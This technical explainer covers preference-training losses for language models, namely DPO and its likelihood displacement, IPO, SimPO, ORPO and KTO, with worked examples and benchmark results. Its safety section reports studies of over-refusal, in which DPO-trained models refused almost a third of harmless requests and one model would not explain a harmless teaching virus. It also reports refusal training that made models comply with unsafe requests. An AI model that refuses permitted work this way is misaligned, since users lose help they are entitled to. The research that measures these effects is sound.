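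The probability of the preferred response fell most when "Yes" was preferred over "No", but this was harmless because the probability moved to other spellings of "Yes". The harmful shifts came from pairs of responses with similar meanings. Earlier explanations for such falls were limited model capacity, long responses or conflicts between training examples. The last two don't apply here, because the setting had only one prompt and one-word responses.

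### Why it happens

A language model stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary. To score a candidate for the next token, it takes the dot product of that token's vector and its hidden state, a vector that summarises the text so far. When the chosen and rejected responses are each a single token, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

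Suppose the vectors have one dimension, running from negative to affirmative, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so training pushes the hidden state in the affirmative direction. Moving it one unit changes the score of "Never" by −3, "No" by −2 and "Yes" by +2. "No" gains on "Never", which lowers the loss, and "Yes" gains on both. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same geometry determines which tokens gain.

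For longer responses, they derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. If H is the sum of the hidden states over a response's tokens, then

CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − ‖H(chosen)‖²

A higher score means the responses are more similar and, according to the theory, that training will cause more displacement. To test this, the researchers ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets by score and trained on groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking. In the main results, the order of the groups by score perfectly matched their order by displacement. Training on high-scoring groups made the chosen responses much less likely, while training on low-scoring groups made them more likely. The number of edits between the two responses, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, was almost no help in predicting displacement.

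Displacement is therefore not inevitable, because the low-scoring groups show that the log-probabilities of chosen responses can rise. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that displacement should be inevitable. If the chosen responses are typical samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio equals minus a KL divergence, which can't be above zero, so any change in the policy must lower their log-probabilities on average. But the responses annotators prefer are not a random sample of what the model writes.

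The same work describes a "squeezing effect", in which pushing a response down lowers the probability of almost everything except the model's most confident output. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. One gradient step of size 1 on the scores behind these probabilities, aimed only at lowering the third token, changes them to 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. The second token also loses probability, and if it belonged to the chosen response, an upward push of the same size might not fully make up for the loss.

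Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler explanation in *BPO*. It is easier to make a rejected response less likely than to make a chosen response more likely, because probability taken from the rejected response can go to any other text, but the chosen response is one particular sequence of tokens.

The DPO loss does little to prevent any of this. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss also follows from a different objective, which penalises distance from the reference model only on the responses in the dataset. Under that objective, if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the best policy cuts both the chosen and the rejected response to at most 37% of their reference probability. The figure comes from the KL formula, in which each response contributes an amount proportional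 to t log t, where t is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. This amount is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. A full KL divergence also penalises the probability that moves to other responses, but the restricted one doesn't.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues' most worrying result concerns safety. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used DPO to try to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench test set, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them.

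After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell similarly on held-out prompts. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, which Gemma refused before training but complied with afterwards.

The preference pairs can explain the drop in the refusal rate, but the usual trade-off between safety and usefulness can't, because the models had no competing goal such as helpfulness. The models were already fairly safe, so more than 70% of the prompts had produced two refusals. DPO was therefore lowering the probability of one refusal in favour of another very similar one, as in the "No" and "Never" experiment but with full sentences. Choosing between same-type responses at random gave similar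 results, so the way the reward model ranked refusals didn't cause the drop. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals also reduced the refusal rate.

Any team that further trains a model on the model's own responses could end up with such data. As the model improves, its two responses will more often be nearly the same.

### Remedies

The most common remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen response:

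total loss = DPO loss − λ × log π(chosen)

where λ sets the strength of the extra term. In the bread example, the intended outcome leaves response A at −40 nats and the displaced one leaves it at −44. The extra term is 40λ in the first case and 44λ in the second, so the two outcomes no longer have the same loss.

The other approach is to change the data. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. The SFT term also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Training on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many models also caused no displacement.

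Discarding at least 85% of the data is wasteful, and that threshold comes from a dataset with unusually many near-duplicates. On other datasets too, a model should learn more from a pair whose two responses differ in the way that matters, which for safety training means one refusal and one harmful response. Computing the scores takes only one pass of the model over the dataset.

Several groups have changed the loss instead. Sun and colleagues replace the difference between the two implicit rewards with the smaller of two numbers, the chosen response's implicit reward and the negative of the rejected one's. In the intended bread outcome, these are 0.2 and 0.3, so the loss is 0.598. In the displaced outcome, they are −0.2 and 0.7, so the loss is 0.798. The gradient then acts only to raise the chosen response's implicit reward until the two numbers are equal. A further setting can shrink the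 rejected response's number.

They tested this on mathematics problems, pairing correct and incorrect solutions from eight attempts at each problem. These are average scores over five benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 35.0 |
| SFT | 44.4 |
| DPO | 41.0 |
| DPOP (DPO with a penalty when the chosen response falls) | 44.9 |
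| Sun and colleagues' method, logistic loss | 44.5 |
| Sun and colleagues' method, hinge loss | 46.7 |

DPO did worse than plain SFT, which fits the idea that lowering the probability of a correct solution does harm when few other texts are also correct. The new method's lead is less clear than its headline score suggests, because with the same logistic loss as DPO it gained 3.5 points and finished just behind DPOP. The benchmarks are also small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so DPO's 6.7% is two correct answers and the best method's 30% is nine.

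Pipano and colleagues change the measure of distance from the reference model by replacing t log t with ½(log t)². This function is lowest at t = 1, so the formula no longer rewards cutting a response's probability. In the resulting loss, the effective beta for a response rises as the response becomes less likely. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit summaries for four passes and report competitive performance and less displacement than with DPO.

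### Safety training in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has found the opposite problem to the one in the refusal experiment. Cherednichenko and Klypa started from the base versions of eight open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3. They applied SFT and then trained on about 27,000 safety comparisons from the dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared DPO with several alternatives, including their own loss, Suan. Averaged over the eight models, the results include these:

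| Measure | SFT | DPO | Suan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | 39.6% | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) | 1.9% | 31.7% | 4.0% |
| Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 (AlpacaEval prompts) | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

DPO made the models much safer, but they then refused almost a third of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. One Mistral model refused to explain how to make a harmless virtual virus for teaching. The likelihood of the chosen responses also fell sharply in the run that the researchers tracked, which used Gemma 2.

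DPO made the models refuse less in Razin and colleagues' study and more in Cherednichenko and Klypa's, probably because the studies used different kinds of preference pairs. Most of Razin and colleagues' pairs contained two refusals, so lowering the probability of the rejected response also made refusals in general less likely. Cherednichenko and Klypa used the dataset's safety labels to pair safe responses with unsafe ones. Lowering the probability of the unsafe responses makes the model less likely to comply, even with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

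That spillover also occurs beyond DPO, in safety training more generally. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that the refusal rate for harmless but toxic-sounding prompts rose above 20%, and that the problem appeared early in training. An update on a harmful prompt also changes the model's behaviour on similar prompts. The paper measured how strongly an update on one prompt affects another, and the toxic-sounding harmless prompts were very close to the toxic ones by this measure. A better preference loss can reduce these unnecessary refusals, but the training data also needs harmless prompts with helpful responses.

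Suan has two parts. One compares the chosen and rejected responses without the reference model and puts less weight on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. The other, multiplied by beta, is a penalty on each response separately:

log cosh(log-ratio / 2)

The penalty is zero when a response's probability hasn't changed and grows as the probability rises or falls. In the bread example, it totals 1.29 for the intended outcome and 3.24 for the displaced one. Suan avoided most of the extra refusals but let through more than twice as many harmful requests as DPO.

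The comparison somewhat favours Suan, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings but used published defaults for the other losses. They also trained low-rank adapters with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, 200 times the rate in the original DPO experiments. Adapters usually need a higher rate than full training, but a lower rate than this might have done less damage. The results also depended on beta. At 0.01, DPO's output on Llama 3.1 collapsed so badly that its safety score became meaningless.

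Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, also attribute the problem to an imbalance between the two responses. They find that models learn the two responses in a safety pair unevenly, which leads to overfitting, so they adjust the strength of training on each response to compensate. They report better safety with competitive general abilities.

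Preventing displacement doesn't prevent every harm from preference training. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) tested a length-adjusted form of DPO with an added SFT term. The term largely stopped the chosen responses from becoming less likely, but the model still lost ability on tasks outside the training target. The experiment didn't test the method without the SFT term, so it can't show how much greater the loss would have been.

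### What DPO needs

Both responses in a pair must answer the same prompt. If the prompts differed, the two Z terms would not cancel, and the loss would compare rewards with different, unknown offsets.

The reference model should be close to the source of the responses. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that produced them. If it isn't available, as with many public datasets, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use that as the reference. Cherednichenko and Klypa consider this substitute unconvincing because it doesn't restore the conditions that the theory assumes. Sampling fresh pairs from the current model avoids the mismatch but makes DPO more complicated.

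Direct preference optimisation needs a low learning rate and few passes over the data. The original default settings were a beta of 0.1 (0.5 for summarisation), a batch of 64 pairs and a learning rate that rose to 10⁻⁶ over the first 150 steps. Sun and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and two passes over their mathematics data. One to three passes is a sensible range to try, starting with one, because quality can peak before the first pass ends, as it did in the overoptimisation experiments.

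DPO needs less memory than PPO because it uses two models, the policy and the reference model, rather than four. Since the preference pairs are fixed, developers can compute the reference log-probabilities once and store them. If they train a low-rank adapter, they can also recover the reference model by switching the adapter off.

The training loss alone is a poor guide to progress because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. It is the same when they are +2 and −3 as when they are −2 and −7. Rafailov and colleagues' published code returns the implicit reward of every response alongside the loss. Plotting the chosen and rejected rewards separately shows whether the chosen responses are becoming less likely, and reading a sample of the policy's new outputs shows what it generates instead.

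## Other losses for preference pairs: IPO, SimPO and ORPO

Soon after DPO appeared, researchers began changing its loss to correct particular faults. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) limits how far training pushes apart the two responses in a pair. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) corrects for length and drops the reference model. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines preference training with SFT.

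### IPO: a fixed target for the gap

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the DPO loss averaged over many such judgements is lowest at a margin of log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, which is a gap of 13.9 nats between the log-ratios when beta is 0.1. If they prefer A 99% of the time, the best gap is 46 nats. If they always prefer A, there is no best gap, because the loss, −log σ(margin), keeps falling as the margin grows. Training therefore keeps widening the gap, and a higher beta slows this down but doesn't limit how large the gap can get.

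Most preference datasets hold only one judgement per pair, so nearly every pair looks as if one response always wins. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a few more judgements may not help. If people prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, three judgements will all favour A about half the time. The policy that minimises the DPO loss then gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected than DPO because its reward model never fits the data perfectly, which keeps the scores finite.

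Their remedy starts from a more general objective, in which the policy maximises

average Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the fixed distribution that supplied the responses for comparison, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. Log-odds put great weight on near-certain wins. Raising the win probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31 to Ψ, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds 0.41. IPO uses the probability itself, so the same two steps add 0.009 and 0.1. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the KL penalty never becomes negligible.

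For a stored preference pair, this leads to a squared loss:

loss = (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected − 1 / (2β))²

The target is 1 / (2β) because the derivation counts each pair in both orders. The target gap is 1/β with the winner first and zero with the loser first. The best compromise is halfway between them, which is 5 nats when β is 0.1 and 1 nat when β is 0.5.

In the stale bread example, training moved the log-ratios to +2 and −3. The gap between them is 5, so at a beta of 0.1 the IPO loss is zero and the pair contributes no gradient. If the gap grew to 8, the IPO loss would rise to 9 and training would reduce the gap, while the DPO loss would fall from 0.474 to 0.371.

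Azar and colleagues claimed better results than DPO only on toy problems with two to four possible responses, and they trained no language model. In the simplest problem, the reference model gives responses A and B equal probability, and A is always preferred. DPO ends up giving A a probability of 100% at any beta. IPO gives A 99% at a beta of 0.1 and 62% at a beta of 1, so a higher beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as intended.

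IPO sets the same target gap for every pair, even when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. The reference model gave A a log-probability of −42 nats and B −38, so a gap of 5 puts A ahead by only 1 nat. At a beta of 0.2 the target is 2.5, and training would stop with A still 1.5 nats less likely than B. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks a pair wrongly whenever the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1 / (2β).

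IPO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement either, since log-ratios of −2 and −7 also give a loss of zero. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the loss controls the ratio between the two responses but not how far each one drifts from the reference model.

### Using the strength of a preference

IPO gives every pair the same target, whether the chosen response was far better or only slightly better. Where ratings are available, the target can vary. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, convert the difference between two ratings into a target probability, p = σ(k × difference), where k is a tunable scale. Their loss is

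loss = −p × log σ(margin) − (1 − p) × log σ(−margin)

which is lowest when the margin equals k times the difference. Suppose k is 0.5 and beta is 0.1. Ratings of 9 and 7 give a target probability of 73% and a gap of 10 nats, while ratings of 9 and 8 give 62% and 5 nats.

Kim and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and scored it on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. When trained on GPT-4's ratings, the model scored 7.53 with their method and 7.40 with DPO, a small difference on such a small benchmark. When trained on Reddit users' votes, it scored 7.23 with their method and 6.49 with DPO, which was below the SFT model's 6.84. Votes are a noisy measure of quality, and a narrow lead in votes should probably count for less than a wide one. IPO, which they tried only on the GPT-4 ratings, scored 6.50.

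A reward model, rather than ratings, can supply the preference strengths. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, train the policy so that the gap between two implicit rewards matches a scaled version of the gap between the reward model's scores. In their framework, IPO has a constant target of one half and DPO has an infinite one. In any such method, a wrong score or rating affects the size of the update as well as its direction.

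### Length bias

People and AI judges tend to prefer longer responses, and DPO exaggerates this. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the effect on Anthropic's dialogue data and the Reddit summaries. In the dialogue data, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote responses about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data. Lower values of beta made them even longer.

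One reason is that a log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Raising every token's log-probability by 0.02 nats adds 1 nat to the log-ratio of a 50-token response but 10 nats to that of a 500-token response. When the chosen response is longer, a small increase per token is enough to widen the gap between the two log-ratios.

Some of DPO's apparent gain in quality therefore comes from longer responses. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tested the TÜLU 2 models before and after DPO, first on the usual AlpacaEval benchmark and then against baseline responses of similar length. Matching the lengths reduced the gain in win rate from 4.7 to 3.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 8.3 to 7.0 points for the 70-billion-parameter model, so most of the improvement remained.

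Park and colleagues' correction subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward. Carried through the DPO derivation, the penalty becomes an extra term in the loss:

loss = −log σ(margin + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected))

With α at 0.01 and a chosen response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is +1. At the start of training, this cuts the weight of the pair's update from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter response was chosen. With the penalty, models trained at a low beta wrote responses about as long as those of plain DPO at a beta of 0.5, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. GPT-4 was the judge, and its bias toward longer responses would have worked against the shorter ones.

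Other corrections change how the loss counts tokens. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports better scores with responses 10% to 40% shorter. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, instead estimate the annotators' bias during training. They add a learned bias term to the margin when one response in a pair has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. On 30,847 judgements from 227 real annotators, this removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality.

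Ferrara and colleagues also prove that preference data alone can't determine how much of the preference for length to remove. If all annotators favour long responses equally, their choices look the same whether this preference is a bias or longer responses really are better, so somebody has to decide how long the responses should be.

### SimPO: average log-probability and no reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, identified another mismatch in DPO, whose implicit reward compares the policy with the reference model even though the policy generates text without it. A chosen response can therefore have a higher implicit reward than the rejected one but still be less likely under the policy. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

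SimPO uses that average as the reward:

loss = −log σ(β × (log π(chosen) / length of chosen − log π(rejected) / length of rejected) − γ)

Gamma (γ) is a margin that the difference between the two rewards must exceed before the loss becomes small. Beta only scales the rewards here, since the formula has no KL penalty. Meng and colleagues mostly used a beta of 2 to 2.5 and a gamma of 0.3 to 1.6.

Suppose the preferred response on stale bread, A, has 20 tokens and the rejected response, B, has 10. Before training, A's total log-probability of −42 is lower than B's −38, but its average per token is higher, at −2.1 compared with −3.8. With a beta of 2, the SimPO rewards are −4.2 and −7.6, a difference of 3.4. With a gamma of 1, the loss is −log σ(2.4) = 0.087, so SimPO would change the model little on this pair. DPO starts every pair at a loss of 0.693, regardless of how the reference model ranks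 the two responses.

Both changes raised SimPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, statistically corrected for length, in Meng and colleagues' tests. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model after SFT, DPO scored 15.1% and SimPO 21.5%. SimPO scored 16.8% without the required margin and 11.9% without division by length, which also led to long, repetitive text. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.34 for SimPO, 0.82 for SimPO without the division, and 0.59 for DPO.

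A weaker correlation doesn't guarantee shorter responses. The Mistral model's responses were 26% longer after SimPO than after DPO, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct's were slightly shorter.

The paper's main claim was that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical prompts. A version of Gemma 2 trained with SimPO also ranked first among models under 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by user votes.

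Follow-up tests by Meng and colleagues make it less clear why SimPO led. Adding division by length to ordinary DPO raised the Mistral base model's score from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost level with SimPO, but lowered the score of a Mistral instruction-tuned model from 26.8% to 21.7%. The base model's preference data had a strong length bias, while the instruction-tuned model's data had chosen and rejected responses of similar length. The choice of data also mattered. When a stronger reward model picked the pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO and SimPO tied at 47.5% before the scores were corrected for length, and SimPO led by 53.7% to 48.2% afterward.

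Dropping the reference model saves only a modest share of training memory, because gradients and optimiser data take up much more than the reference model's weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the saving at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model, which is the size of the weights at one or two bytes per parameter. In Meng and colleagues' runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, SimPO used about 10% less memory per GPU and took about 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation. DPO can match the memory saving by using stored reference log-probabilities.

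In exchange, nothing in the loss keeps the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence stayed fairly small, which they attribute partly to a low learning rate and varied data. They acknowledge that a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

### ORPO: one stage instead of two

ORPO addresses a weakness of SFT. When Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model on only the chosen responses from Anthropic's data, the rejected responses also became more likely, because the two kinds of response share a topic and a conversational style. The usual pipeline corrects this in a later preference stage, but ORPO adds a penalty to SFT itself.

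Let P be the average probability per token, which is the exponential of the average log-probability. The odds of a response are P / (1 − P), and the loss is

loss = SFT loss − λ × log σ(log(odds of chosen / odds of rejected))

For the bread responses before training, P is 0.122 for A and 0.022 for B, so the odds are 0.140 and 0.023. Their ratio is 6.1, which makes the second part of the loss 0.15 before multiplying by λ. With λ at 0.1, as Hong and colleagues used for Mistral, it adds only 0.015 to an SFT loss of 2.1 per token, so ORPO is mostly SFT with a mild push away from the rejected response.

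Hong and colleagues chose odds because a plain ratio of probabilities, combined with SFT, lowered the probability of rejected responses too much. If P is 0.8 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the probability ratio is only 2, but the odds ratio is 6. The higher ratio makes the loss smaller, so training lowers the rejected response's probability less. When both probabilities are low, as in the bread example, the two ratios are nearly the same.

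ORPO keeps one model in memory and needs two forward passes per pair, while standard DPO needs four. It also removes the separate SFT run. Hong and colleagues claimed that Mistral 7B, trained with ORPO on one preference dataset, beat larger chat models. The ORPO model scored 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2, against 11.0% for Zephyr, which others had trained from the same base model with SFT and DPO. Both scores have a standard error of about one point. The ORPO model was trained on a cleaned version of the data, and it scored 11.3% when trained on the uncleaned version.

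The ORPO paper's more direct comparison with DPO used a reward model to judge the outputs of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. On Anthropic's data, ORPO beat DPO 42% of the time at 125 million parameters and 71% at 1.3 billion. Some of the DPO baselines look weak, though. For example, the paper's Llama 2 model produced output that could not be evaluated after SFT and DPO.

Repeated responses to the same prompt were more alike after training with ORPO than with DPO. ORPO's SFT term trains the policy to copy every chosen response, so the chosen responses need to be good, not just better than a poor alternative. ORPO may not remove the need for a separate SFT stage, since Meng and colleagues got better results from it when they ran SFT first.

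### Chat scores and mathematics

Meng and colleagues also retested the other losses, tuning the settings of each. These are their results for the Llama 3 base model with 8 billion parameters, where every preference method started from the same SFT model:

| Method | Chat win rate, corrected for length (AlpacaEval 2) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.2% | 46.3% |
| DPO | 18.2% | 38.7% |
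| IPO | 14.4% | 22.7% |
| SimPO | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | 12.2% | 50.0% |

SimPO gained most in chat but lost almost 15 points in mathematics. ORPO gained least in chat and was the only one of the four to improve in mathematics, probably because of its SFT term. But on the instruction-tuned Mistral model, ORPO lost almost 4 points in mathematics. Most of the gains that the original papers reported for these methods were smaller in later controlled tests.

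Adding an SFT term to SimPO had a similar effect, raising Llama-3-8B-Instruct's mathematics score from 55.7% to 64.1% but cutting its chat win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. After users reported that the released SimPO models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge, Meng and colleagues tried lower learning rates. These preserved more of both abilities, but chat scores were slightly worse.

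## Learning from single good-or-bad labels: KTO and BCO

DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO need two responses to the same prompt. A binary label belongs to a single response, so the loss has no second log-ratio to compare with the first. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) instead compares the response's log-ratio with an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the reference model in general. Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) compares the response's implicit reward with the midpoint between the average rewards for good and bad responses.

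### Simple ways to use binary labels

The simplest approach is to discard the bad responses and run SFT on the good ones, but adding more good examples can help only a little. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports win rates for Llama 7B on AlpacaFarm, where an AI judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Llama won 36.7% of the time after SFT on 10,000 example responses and 39.2% after SFT on 52,000.

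Unlikelihood training also uses the bad responses, lowering the probability of each of their tokens, but some of that probability can end up on rare or low-quality tokens. To address this, the Cringe loss samples an alternative to each bad token from the model's own most probable tokens at that point, and trains the model to score the alternative higher. When Xu and colleagues split AlpacaFarm's human comparisons into good and bad labels, one round of training with the Cringe loss reached a win rate of 45.9%. On the same comparisons kept as pairs, DPO reached 50.2% and a pairwise version of the Cringe loss reached 52.0%, so ignoring the pairing lowered the Cringe loss's win rate by about 6 points.

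Conditional SFT trains on both good and bad responses, with a marker before each one that gives its label. The model learns to write good responses after one marker and bad responses after the other, so the developer adds the marker for good responses to the prompt when the model is in use. Training never directly lowers the probability of a bad response.

Reinforcement learning can use the labels directly as rewards, +1 for a good response and −1 for a bad one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *KTO* with an offline version of PPO, in which the policy generated no new responses. They clipped each token's probability ratio to between 0.25 and 4, much wider than usual, because the ratio compared the policy with the fixed reference model rather than with a recent version of itself.

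They trained seven Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on public preference data. GPT-4 compared the models' responses with those that SFT would have used as targets. The PPO variant did about as well as DPO on every model except the largest. Conditional SFT never beat either of them, though the differences were statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. The PPO variant was sensitive to its settings and sometimes unstable, but its results suggested that single labels might be enough with a better loss.

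### The value function of prospect theory

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments with gambles, describes how people value uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome z against a reference point z₀. A $500 bonus is a gain to someone who expected nothing and a loss to someone who expected $1,000. The 1992 version of the theory gives the value as

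v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for a gain

v(z) = −λ × (z₀ − z)^α for a loss

In the experiments behind this value function, the median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25. With these medians, a gain of $100 has a value of 57.5. A gain of $200 has a value of 105.9, less than twice as much, because of diminishing sensitivity. A loss of $100 has a value of −129.5, because λ makes losses count more than gains of the same size.

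Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the amount of money with a response's log-ratio. They also replace the power function, which caused numerical problems in training, with the logistic function σ. The logistic function flattens in both directions, so it keeps the diminishing sensitivity, and β sets how quickly it flattens. They replace λ with two weights, λ_D for desirable responses and λ_U for undesirable ones.

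KTO's reference point is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. A good response therefore counts as a gain only if its log-ratio is above this average. DPO has the same form, but its reference point is the log-ratio of the rejected response.

The link to human psychology is loose. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people almost certainly value text differently from money. By default, the weights on good and bad responses are equal, which removes loss aversion, the best-known feature of prospect theory. For most tasks, they even recommend giving good responses slightly more total weight than bad ones. The formula came from prospect theory, but the case for using it has to rest on the experiments.

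### The KTO loss

For a single labelled response, the loss is

good response: λ_D × (1 − σ(β × (log-ratio − z₀)))

bad response: λ_U × (1 − σ(β × (z₀ − log-ratio)))

The loss falls as a good response's log-ratio rises above the reference point, or as a bad response's log-ratio drops below it. The good and bad responses don't have to come from the same prompt.

In the stale bread example, suppose that annotators labelled response A good and response B bad. Beta is 0.1, the reference point is 1 and both weights are 1. The intended outcome of training had log-ratios of +2 and −3, and the displaced outcome had −2 and −7:

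| Outcome | Loss on A (good) | Loss on B (bad) | KTO total | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended (+2, −3) | 0.475 | 0.401 | 0.876 | 0.474 |
| Displaced (−2, −7) | 0.574 | 0.310 | 0.884 | 0.474 |

As before, the DPO loss is the same for both outcomes. Under KTO with a beta of 0.1, the good response's loss rises from 0.475 in the intended outcome to 0.574 in the displaced one, because its log-probability is 4 nats lower. The bad response's log-probability is also 4 nats lower, which reduces its loss by almost as much, so the total hardly changes. This is because the logistic curve is nearly straight over this range. With a beta of 0.5 the curve bends much more, and the total loss is 0.497 for the intended outcome and 0.836 for the displaced one. KTO's protection against displacement therefore depends heavily on beta.

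### Estimating the reference point

Computing the true KL divergence would mean sampling from the policy during training, which is slow. KTO instead estimates it from text already in the batch by pairing each prompt with the response to the next prompt, so the question about stale bread might be paired with a reply about tax returns. The software then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched responses. If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 3, −1, 0 and 2, the reference point is 1. If the average is negative, the software uses zero, because a KL divergence can't be negative.

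The mismatched pairs require one more forward pass. Ethayarajh and colleagues use them because the matched responses are often in the dataset for being very good or very bad, so their log-ratios are unusually large. A mismatched response isn't a sample from the policy either, so the estimate is biased. They defend the bias by arguing that people don't see everything a model could write and also judge by what they have recently read.

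The reference point makes it harder to lower the loss by making one kind of text more likely regardless of the prompt. If training made confident-sounding text more likely after every prompt, the mismatched responses would become more likely too. The reference point would rise along with the good response's log-ratio, and the loss would stay the same. To lower the loss, the policy has to learn what makes the response good for its own prompt. The software treats the reference point as a constant when it computes gradients, so training doesn't optimize it directly.

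If SFT on the same good responses precedes KTO, the estimate quickly falls to about zero, so developers can fix it at zero and save the extra computation. Without that SFT stage, KTO needs the estimate.

### Data and settings

Each record needs a prompt, a response and a label. Hugging Face's widely used open-source implementation also accepts preference pairs, according to its documentation, *KTO Trainer*. It automatically splits each pair into two records, labelling the chosen response good and the rejected one bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this conversion naive. It labels a good response bad whenever the other one was slightly better. If people rated the responses, developers can use a threshold to turn the ratings into labels, and can give more weight to responses with extreme ratings.

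Real labels are often lopsided. The rule of Ethayarajh and colleagues is to choose the weights so that

(λ_D × number of good responses) / (λ_U × number of bad responses)

lies between 1 and 1.5. With 1,000 good and 10,000 bad labels and λ_U at 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. They found this range by trial. It suits benchmarks that mainly reward good responses, and they suggest going below 1 where avoiding bad output matters more, as in preventing toxic text. Hugging Face recommends a narrower range of 1 to 4/3, which would put λ_D between 10 and 13.3.

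The two sources disagree more on the learning rate:

| Setting | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | start at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | usually at most 10⁻⁶ when beta is 0.1 |
| Responses processed together | at least 2 | at least 4 |
| Responses per update | 8 to 128 | 16 to 128 |

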